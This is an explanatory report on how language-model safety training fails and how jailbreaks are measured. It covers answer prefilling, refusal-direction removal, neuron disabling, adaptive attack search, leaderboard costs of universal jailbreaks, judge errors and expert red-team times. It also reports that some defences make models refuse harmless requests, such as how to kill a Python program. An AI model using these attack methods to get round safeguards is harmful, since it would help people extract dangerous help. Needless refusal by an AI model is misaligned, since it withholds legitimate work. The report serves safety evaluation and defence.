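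An attacker who gets the model past the opening words of its answer is therefore much less likely to be refused. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama continued with harmful content in 42% of cases, and with 40 tokens, in 57%. This attack requires an interface that lets the user write the start of the model's answer, which anyone running an open-weight model has and which Anthropic also offered for Claude at the time. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the model's predictions most for the opening tokens, and raised the share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

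Safety training may mainly affect how a response opens, for two reasons. First, Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example answers don't start explaining how to make a bomb and then refuse halfway through. Second, during reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would have written next.

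*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on how training adjusts the weights. When a model trains to reproduce a text, the push on the score of each correct token is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. An unlikely opening word with p = 0.02 gets a push of 0.98. If each later word of the refusal is almost certain once the refusal has begun, say p = 0.99, it gets a push of only 0.01. The paper's theorem assumes probabilities close to 1. In the two Llama models measured, the average probability rose sharply after the opening but only to around 0.5, which would reduce the push without eliminating it. The explanation probably accounts for part of the effect.

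### Refusal as a direction inside the model

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's activations, the numbers computed while processing and generating text. A list of several thousand activations can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction in that space.

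"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports that refusal in 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, depends on a single direction in each model's internal activations. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, removing the direction raised the share that Qwen 7B answered from 7% to 79%. For Llama 2 7B, the share rose from zero to 23% with the developer's default safety instructions in place, and to 80% without them. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, though accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family.

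The same experiments suggest that some prompt attacks work by reducing activity along this direction. In one small model, a string of gibberish that defeated refusal lowered this activity to about the level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. Arditi and colleagues tested only one such string on one model, so the explanation may not hold more generally.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, and questions too incomplete to answer. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding any of them still made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and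 harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left in place 30% to 50% of the refusals in categories unrelated to safety.

A model may also answer a request that its own internal signals mark as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal and leave the harmfulness signal intact. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm inside a model become easier to detect as a harmful answer gets longer. Both findings support using classifiers that read a model's internal signals, which could detect harm when the model fails to refuse.

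Safety training can also depend on a small number of neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, disabled the neurons most closely tied to safety in four open models with two to eight billion parameters, disabling 1% of the neurons in the relevant layers each round. They scored answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. Each model averaged between 0.71 and 0.81 when they counted only the highest-scoring answer to each request over five rounds.

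### What stronger training buys

Developers can try to deepen safety training that is too shallow. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples in which the answer often starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on these examples, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
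| GCG, on two sets of requests | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings, on two sets of requests | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The model lost little usefulness. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, still worked almost one time in five.

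*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from training in stages, which suppressed harmful tokens well beyond the opening words of an answer. Over the whole answer, the suppression was about three times as strong as with standard direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

Adversarial training takes this further. The developer searches for inputs that defeat the current model, trains the model to refuse them, and repeats the process. Formally, the aim is to find the weights θ that minimise the average, over harmful requests x, of

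maxₐ L(θ, a(x)),

where a is a way of disguising the request and L is large when the model answers it. The difficulty lies in the maximum. No developer can search every disguise, so in practice the model trains against the worst ones that the search happened to find.

Claude v1.3 is an early example of these gaps. Anthropic appears to have trained it specifically to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. But for every request in the main set, at least one other method still worked. The training also made the model refuse a harmless request placed inside one of the role-play prompts.

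Representation-based methods train on the model's activations instead of only on its words. The best-known, circuit breakers, redirects the activations that normally lead to harmful output so that the model can't continue the answer. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko compared it on Llama 3 8B with Deep Refusal and their own method, Addition by Subtraction. Deep Refusal trains a model to keep refusing even when someone removes its refusal direction. Addition by Subtraction disables the most important safety neurons during training so that other parts of the model have to learn to refuse, and then restores them.

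| Defence on Llama 3 8B | Harmful requests answered, average of ten prompt attacks | Harm score with refusal direction removed | Harm score with safety neurons removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 48% | 0.75 | 0.84 | 5% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 0.24 | 0.79 | 4% |
| Deep Refusal | 22% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 48% |
| Addition by Subtraction | 18% | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1% |

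Circuit breakers cut the success rate of prompt attacks by two thirds without increasing wrongful refusals, but did almost nothing against this way of removing neurons. Deep Refusal withstood both kinds of tampering, but it refused nearly half of the harmless requests, which were questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python program.

Addition by Subtraction looks best overall, but its inventors ran the comparison. The figures for wrongful refusals are probably too favourable, because the inventors trained the model on 150 prompts from the same collection as the 100 test prompts, and the training data for circuit breakers included the whole collection. With only 100 test prompts, the difference between 4% and 1% is three prompts. The method did less well on a smaller Llama model, where it reduced the success rate of prompt attacks from 53% to 33%.

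Some developers train models to reason over written safety rules before they answer, which could help with both of the causes that Wei and colleagues proposed. The model can work out what an encoded request means before judging it, and a written rule can specify which goal takes priority when two conflict. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, reports that the model's behavior on safety prompts changed throughout the reasoning and the final answer, with little change on ordinary prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a conversation and commit to a decision before replying. This moves the effect of training from the opening words to the assessment and the decision. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the safety of the reply changed with it, so an attacker who can mislead the assessment may still get a harmful answer. These measurements show where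 training has changed a model, but they don't measure how many jailbreaks it prevents.

### Human feedback and written principles

None of these experiments was a controlled comparison of RLHF and constitutional training, which would require training copies of one model by each method on the same requests and then attacking them in the same way. Wei and colleagues defeated both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on every request in their main set, but the two models also differed in size, data and the attacks their developers had already trained them to resist. The results therefore can't isolate the effect of the training method.

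Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of training method matters less than one might expect. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 models they studied, including some trained on preferences between answers and others trained only by fine-tuning on examples. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and direct preference optimisation all concentrate learning on early tokens because they learn from text one token at a time. Constitutional training uses the same kinds of steps with a different source of judgements, so it probably has the same weakness.

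### Static and adaptive attacks

The comparison of circuit breakers and its rivals used static prompt attacks, meaning that the testers applied the same ten ways of rewriting requests to every model. Researchers often test defences like this because it takes little compute and makes results easy to compare. Stronger tests need a lot of compute. In its standard form, GCG makes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to optimise a string of only 20 tokens.

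A static test measures whether a defence stops attacks that somebody wrote for a different target. Suppose a defence blocks 99% of the attacks on a fixed list. An attacker who tries 500 new variants, each with an independent 1% chance of success, will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, but an adaptive attacker also learns from failed attempts and can tailor the next one to the defence.

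In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, including circuit breakers. Their success rates were above 90% against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for most. The 16% measured for circuit breakers against ten older attacks is therefore a poor estimate of what a determined attacker would achieve.

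Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their result shows that these defences don't stop a well-resourced attacker. Some of them may still make attacks difficult enough to deter a curious user, but measuring that would need a separate test.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko ran one adaptive test, in which the attacker anticipates the defence and disables three times as many neurons. Harm scores rose from 0.11–0.33 to 0.25–0.39, still well below those of the undefended models. The researchers didn't adapt the prompt attacks in the same way.

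### From small models to deployed systems

These experiments let researchers change one thing and observe the effect. They can reverse the rules in a prompt, supply the first five words of an answer, or remove a single direction from the model's activations. If the model then stops refusing, they have good evidence that the change was the cause in that model.

It is harder to tell whether the same cause operates in much larger commercial models. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to the best proprietary systems. Results can change in either direction with scale. One popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% to GPT-4, while encoded requests worked far better on GPT-4. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also cautions that finding refusal in a few components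 of some models doesn't show that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

A commercial system also has account checks, filters and monitoring around the model. Someone with only a chat window can't use an attack that needs access to the model's activations, and the filters may block a prompt that would work on the model alone. In the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, the share of defences tested on production services was less than half the share of attacks tested on them.

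Experiments on open-weight models are much closer to real attacks, because an attacker can download the model and do everything the researchers did. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing the refusal direction from a model with 70 billion parameters costs less than $5 in computing.

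## Standardised tests with a fixed set of attacks

A standardised test applies the same attacks, requests and scoring rules to every model, which is necessary for comparing how hard different commercial services are to jailbreak. Most such tests are static, which makes it practical to cover thousands of attacks.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four developers' flagship models for FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* between late June and mid-July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Developers tend to patch the exact prompts that circulate, so the team usually kept the idea behind a technique but wrote a new version.

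Of the 67 techniques, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example through role play. The other 44 modify an attack by adding material to it, changing the form of the text, or sending a fixed follow-up message. Combining them gives more than 100 million possible attacks. The team ran 1,500 of these on each model. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced red-teamer built the other 500 from techniques that tend to work.

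The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half were plainer requests with obvious harmful intent. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack had to pass three stages in a domain:

1. The team tried the attack on 8 requests and kept it if it worked on at least 4.
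2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests and kept those that worked on at least 12.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack that reached 75% was a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
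| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The random attacks and the expert's attacks tended to succeed in the same domains (a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and domain), so the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in several domains at once.

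Grok and Gemini had poor results except in biology. Random search found no universal biological jailbreak for either model. The expert also found none for Grok 4.5, although ten had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

A likely reason is that the services filter biology more heavily. When Timm and colleagues sent the requests without a jailbreak, all four services blocked 81% to 100% of the biological ones before the model generated anything. Grok's and Gemini's services blocked none of the explosives or cyber requests at this stage. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's system resisted every chemical attack even though its service blocked fewer than 3% of the chemical requests before generation, so the model's own refusals or a later filter must have stopped the attacks.

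### What a universal jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI calculated the averages of $58 and $278 by dividing what it spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The random search therefore cost about $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. FAR.AI claimed in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain on Grok 4.5. The technical results don't support this, because no attack was universal for biology on that model.

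An attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the effort needed to find the first. They imagined an attacker who tries the candidate attacks in random order, testing each on 8 requests and discarding it if fewer than 4 succeed. The attacker then tests each remaining attack on a total of 103 requests and stops at the first one that succeeds on at least 75% of them. A sample of 103 is large enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker attack and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one.

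The estimated cost is

c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (V / W) · R,

where c is the average price of an attempt, s is the share of candidates that survive the first 8 requests, V is the number of candidates, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and R is a correction for redundancy. Suppose an attempt costs one cent, 10% of 1,000 candidates survive the first test, and 10 would pass both. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate on average and goes through about 100 candidates, which comes to 1,750 attempts, or $17.50 before the correction.

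The correction is there because ten working jailbreaks may be ten versions of one idea. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two attacks by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, leaving out techniques common to every candidate. If one attack uses techniques A, B and C and another uses A, B and D, they share two out of four, so the overlap is 0.5. The effective number of different jailbreaks is then

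N = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ,

where wᵢ is the probability that attack i passes both tests, ρᵢⱼ is the overlap between attacks i and j (1 for an attack with itself), and the lower sum runs over all pairs, including each attack with itself. For ten equally good attacks with no overlap, N is 10. If every pair has an overlap of 0.5, N is 100/55, or about 1.8. R is the first number divided by the second, in this case 5.5, and the estimated cost rises from $17.50 to about $96.

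This correction is debatable. An attacker who draws at random from the same pool will find one of ten near-copies as quickly as one of ten unrelated attacks, because only the number of working attacks matters. Redundancy matters more when the attacker has a different collection of techniques, or when the developer has fixed one weakness and disabled all the attacks that relied on it. The corrected figure therefore partly measures how many separate weaknesses a system has.

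| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, with the 8-request screen | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Grok 4.5, without it | $719 | over $14,200 | $838 | $925 | $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the screen | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without it | $3,300 | over $14,200 | $2,800 | $1,900 | $6,200 |

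For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in every domain. The order of the models stayed the same whichever settings the team changed, but the order of the domains is less reliable. By the plain average, cyber was Grok's cheapest domain at $24, but by the corrected estimate it was the most expensive of the four domains where Grok was jailbroken. This could be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies, or because many candidates passed the first test and failed the second.

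FAR.AI's headline gap of more than a hundredfold also mixes the two methods, since it compares a plain average of $58 with a lower bound from the second formula. With the corrected estimate for both, Grok's median across the domains is $164, and the gap is still very large, at least 87-fold.

These prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's collection of techniques and its software for combining and scoring them. They exclude the work of building those tools and the risk of losing an account. Someone without the tools might pay much more, or might copy a working jailbreak from a forum for free.

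### What a search that finds nothing can rule out

If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and one who makes 3,000 has about a 95% chance. A low success rate therefore offers little protection against automated search unless each attempt takes the attacker some effort, time or money. For instance, if the service closes an account after 100 blocked prompts, an attacker needs ten accounts to make 1,000 attempts.

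The same arithmetic applies when a tester finds no successful attacks. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of this kind would work. This bound is the success rate p at which all 1,000 attacks would fail 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05. For n attacks, the bound is approximately 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

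There could still be many jailbreaks. FAR.AI's random attacks came from a space of more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. Even if only one combination in 100,000 worked, there would be 1,000 working jailbreaks, and a random sample of 1,000 attacks would have about a 1% chance of including any of them.

The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way. FAR.AI's program spread its attacks evenly over the 23 techniques that can carry a request and chose the rest at random. On Grok 4.5, these attacks worked 6.3% of the time, while attacks that an expert chose from the same 67 techniques worked 77% of the time. As an estimate of the expert's success rate, the first figure is too low by a factor of twelve. The 500 expert attacks that failed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are useful evidence, but they aren't a random sample of what experts could do, so the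 rule of three can't be applied to them to bound the success rate of expert attacks.

FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 also relies on the rule of three. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least that an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. But the formula gives an average cost. If the true rate were at the upper bound, an attacker with a tenth of the average budget would still succeed about 10% of the time. The figure is also identical for every model and for attackers with and without the first test, although prices and numbers of attempts differ. It is best understood as a common ceiling on what this test could measure, and it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

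### Why the Minimal Standard is a minimum

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, developers must deploy safeguards that stop every known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Several developers already run defences that achieve this, and the methods are public, so FAR.AI treats failure as proof that a system is behind the state of the art. It doesn't treat a pass as proof that the system is secure.

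A pass means so little mainly because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks. Running a separate search against each model for thousands of attacks and hundreds of requests would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where static attacks stop making progress. A public standard also becomes easier to pass over time, because developers can train on the techniques it lists. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

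*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, shows the effect of leaving out adaptive attacks. It covers Fable 5 and its predecessor Opus 4.8, which both resisted every attack from FAR.AI, and the later Fable 5.1. The attacks used up to 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, with an uncensored open-weight model acting as the attacker. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different developer, rated the answer harmful.

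| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role play | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| One prompt, rewritten after each refusal (only part of the requests) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| Several prompts at once, with the best ones developed further | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

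The percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks, because each request was tried in six fixed disguises but with only one adaptive search, which used many queries. Counted per request, the fixed disguises worked on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The branching search in the last row succeeded on about 8 times as many requests for Opus 4.8 and 23 times as many for Fable 5. Most of its successes came within the first few steps, so an attacker doesn't need a long search.

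Opus 4.8 is the clearest example of what FAR.AI's test can miss. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, including cyber, but the branching search got harmful answers to 11.4% of the cybersecurity requests, and repeated rewriting got them to 18.5%. A technique that works on one request in ten falls far below the 75% bar, but a patient attacker with a single question may still get an answer. Fable 5 did much better on cybersecurity, answering 0.6% of requests under the branching search, and its failures were mostly in other areas, such as misinformation.

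The persuasive rewrite in the second row never uses the target's response, so it is a static attack by FAR.AI's definition, but it worked almost as often against Fable 5.1 as the branching search. Unlike the fixed disguises, it uses new wording for each request, which may matter as much as adapting to the target's responses.

Across the two tests run on all three models, attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 5.8% against the older Opus 4.8 and 2.7% against Fable 5. This suggests that safeguards can get worse from one release to the next, but Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference. Rerunning the tests on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would show how much.

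How often a model replies also affects these scores. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of the attempts in those two tests, and Opus 4.8 to 9%. Among attempts that got a reply, the branching search succeeded at similar rates, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. An empty response is still a failed attack, so Fable 5's lower overall rate is real protection. But that protection seems to come from the system declining to answer, and when Fable 5 does reply, it isn't much harder to mislead than Opus 4.8.

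### Scores with and without an attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, uses its AILuminate jailbreak test to measure how safely a system responds to ordinary prompts and to jailbreak prompts. It calls the difference the Resilience Gap. A system that responds safely to 95% of ordinary prompts and 75% of jailbreak prompts would have a gap of 20 points. All 39 models tested responded less safely to jailbreak prompts than to ordinary ones.

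The gap between a system's safety scores with and without an attack separates the effect of the attack from the system's general tendency to respond unsafely. A buyer also needs both scores, because a small gap doesn't mean a system is safe. A system that responds safely 60% of the time without an attack and 58% with one has a gap of only two points, but it is much less safe than the first system in both conditions.

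MLCommons has also proposed a method for choosing the attacks in such tests. Testers often use whatever prompts they have collected, so two organisations may both claim to cover jailbreaks while testing different things. Under the proposed method, testers assign each attack to exactly one category, based on how it manipulates the model, and record how they generated it. This would make coverage easier to check, though it can't make the list of attacks complete. The draft international standard that MLCommons follows accepts that jailbreaks "cannot be completely prevented".

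Neither a gap nor a low attack success rate measures how many legitimate requests a system refuses. A chatbot that refused everything would rank first on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Scale AI's *Fortress* addresses this by pairing each of its more than 1,000 expert-written attack prompts with a harmless one and reporting both harmful answers and needless refusals. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) compared more than 120 models on fixed and adaptive jailbreaks and many other tests. They found that models with stronger safety training generally refused more harmless requests. One model scored 99.3 out of 100 for safety but refused a third of the harmless requests.

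### Newer models

FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard with each major release, but the July figures don't cover successors such as Fable 5.1 or Grok 4.7. Other trackers cover them, using different methods. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last on its own leaderboard, which agrees with FAR.AI. In a later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 was third and Fable 5.1 seventh. If F5's method stayed the same, Grok's safeguards improved a great deal within months. However, F5 is a vendor, and its ranking doesn't measure the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

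Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers even newer models on 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These figures are for prompt injection, so they are weak evidence about jailbreaks. The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which is more relevant and fits the results for adaptive attacks.

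Scores can also change without a new model. SecureBio sees scores on BioTIER, its test of biological safeguards, change from one day to the next, and takes this as evidence that developers keep modifying the safeguards around their models. A published result therefore needs to include the test date as well as the model name.

### How automated judges move the scores

A test with hundreds of thousands of answers needs an automated judge, and every result above except the costs of attempts depends on one. Early studies counted any answer that didn't begin with a standard refusal as a jailbreak. This rule errs in both directions, because a model may open cheerfully and then provide nothing useful, or open with a refusal and then give the harmful information anyway. In a small manual check of answers that Franco's judges had confirmed as jailbreaks, about a fifth began with the model refusing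 the request or distancing itself from it.

Judges also differ in what they count as a successful attack. One may count any relevant and willing answer, while another requires specific and convincing detail. The requests can also be ambiguous. FAR.AI noted in *ClearHarm* that many test collections include requests for medical advice or arguments for extreme political opinions, which some developers allow their models to answer. Franco's categories include medical, legal and financial advice, so some of the answers counted there may not break the developer's own rules.

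*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best judge, JADES, divides a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, and it counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. Each set came from a team that had also proposed one of the six judges, but JADES did best on both, so being tested on its own team's data doesn't explain its lead.

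A judge can agree with human labels on most answers and still be wrong about many of the successes it reports. The JailbreakBench judge agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the 330 answers in the second set, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged as jailbreaks were jailbreaks. It flagged about 85 answers, about 55 of them correctly, and missed about 18 of the 73 real jailbreaks. The false positives and misses partly cancelled out, so the measured success rate was 26%, compared with a true rate of 22%.

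The judge's errors don't cancel out when real jailbreaks are rare. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of 1,000 attempts against a well-defended model. A judge that wrongly flags 5.8% of the failures adds about 57 false successes to the 10 real ones, which raises the measured success rate to between 6% and 7%. A small difference between two robust models may therefore come mostly from the judge's errors.

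FAR.AI's test, by contrast, misses many real jailbreaks. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if three automated checks found that it complied with the request, was relevant, and contained enough of the expected harmful details. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, the combined checks wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of real ones. False alarms at that rate can't add up to 75% of the requests in a domain, so the universal jailbreaks found on Grok and Gemini are almost certainly genuine by FAR.AI's definition. That definition doesn't require the information to be correct, which is a matter for capability evaluations.

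The missed jailbreaks are more concerning. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes at random, a technique would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed 33%, even a technique that always worked would be expected to score only 67%, too low to count as universal. The misses can't be entirely random, because the same judge confirmed ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. It probably misses fewer of the full, detailed answers that the best techniques produce. Even so, the counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are probably too low, and the zeros in biology are less convincing than they look.

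This explanation is less likely for the zeros of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen answers from the earlier models Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by hand and, after a second review, found no successful jailbreaks.

The rule for combining judges matters a lot in Franco's results, because the strictest of the five judges confirmed 20% of the answers it evaluated and the most lenient confirmed 66.5%. The table gives the combined success rate of the two attacks used on all three models.

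| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model under every rule, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 swap ranks when one judge is enough to count an attack as successful. The effect was largest for the attack that rewrites one prompt after each refusal. The single model that scored answers during that attack flagged about half of the attempts on Opus 4.8 as successes, while the panel confirmed 7.7%.

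## Expert red teaming measured in hours

When every attack on a fixed list fails, a skilled attacker invents new ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) employs experts to attack leading models this way and has published how long some of their searches took.

### How AISI tests safeguards

AISI's red-teamers pose as attackers, usually by arrangement with the developer, and look for a universal jailbreak. They report what they find so the developer can fix it. Xander Davies, whose team carries out the tests, gave as examples their work with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and with Anthropic on its Constitutional Classifiers.

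The testers may see more than an ordinary user does. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave them grey-box access, a level between ordinary use and full access to the model's weights. They could read the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the labels that the filters gave their messages in real time. A real attacker sees only a refusal or a blocked reply and has to guess which layer caused it.

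AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a strong universal jailbreak as one that extracts forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would. The description includes accuracy because some jailbreaks impair the model so much that its answers are useless. But AISI reports only how often the model complied for its best-known comparison, and it warns that compliance doesn't show whether the information is correct or whether a novice could use it.

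The time covers the experts' work until they have a technique with a high success rate. AISI's account of the tests doesn't define exactly when timing starts, or whether two people working for an hour count as one hour or two. The time presumably excludes what the testers learned and built while attacking earlier models.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI's first technical results, published in May 2024, showed that basic attacks worked on every model it tested. By December 2025, it reported a large improvement in some systems. It had tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the older system, while experts needed more than seven hours on the newer one and had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would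 take far longer.

The attack on the older system succeeded 98% of the time, and the attack on the newer one 89%. AISI calls these rates similar, but the gap widens when an attacker needs many answers. If each request succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who needs ten answers gets them all without a retry 82% of the time on the older system and 31% of the time on the newer one. The fortyfold increase in search time therefore slightly understates how much harder the newer system was to misuse.

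The fortyfold difference may overstate how much safeguards improved over the six months. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase as occurring between model generations, which suggests successive models from one company. AISI names neither system and doesn't say whether the same developer made both. Since AISI also found a tenfold gap between developers among recent models, part of the fortyfold difference could come from comparing two companies.

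AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then, including the one that took seven hours to jailbreak. Davies thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries. In his team's experience, attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever defences improve.

### Variation by domain, developer and access

The charts in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* include three other comparisons, which Davies also presented in his talk.

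| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm, in the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) | 30 |
| Developer, for biological misuse | 30 minutes | about 5 hours | 10 |
| Access to the weights | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (well-defended closed model) | 15 |

Jailbreaks for biological misuse take longer to find partly because developers have built filters specifically for it, which don't cover other requests. AISI also notes that a category with few harmless uses is easier to defend. A filter can block most detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous without inconveniencing many people, but a similar filter on questions about software flaws would obstruct security staff, who legitimately search for them every day. AISI found gaps even within one category, and some models answered certain malicious requests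 without any jailbreak.

This variation explains why reports about the same model can seem to contradict each other. Davies notes that a developer may truthfully describe a model as robust, only for somebody to post toxic output from it online within hours. The developer tested biological requests, while the person online tried something the extra safeguards don't cover.

In the comparison of developers, the weaker closed model took only ten minutes longer to break than the open-weight model. Keeping the weights secret therefore doesn't protect a model much by itself. It mainly helps by letting the developer add filters and fix reported jailbreaks after release. Developers of open models can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

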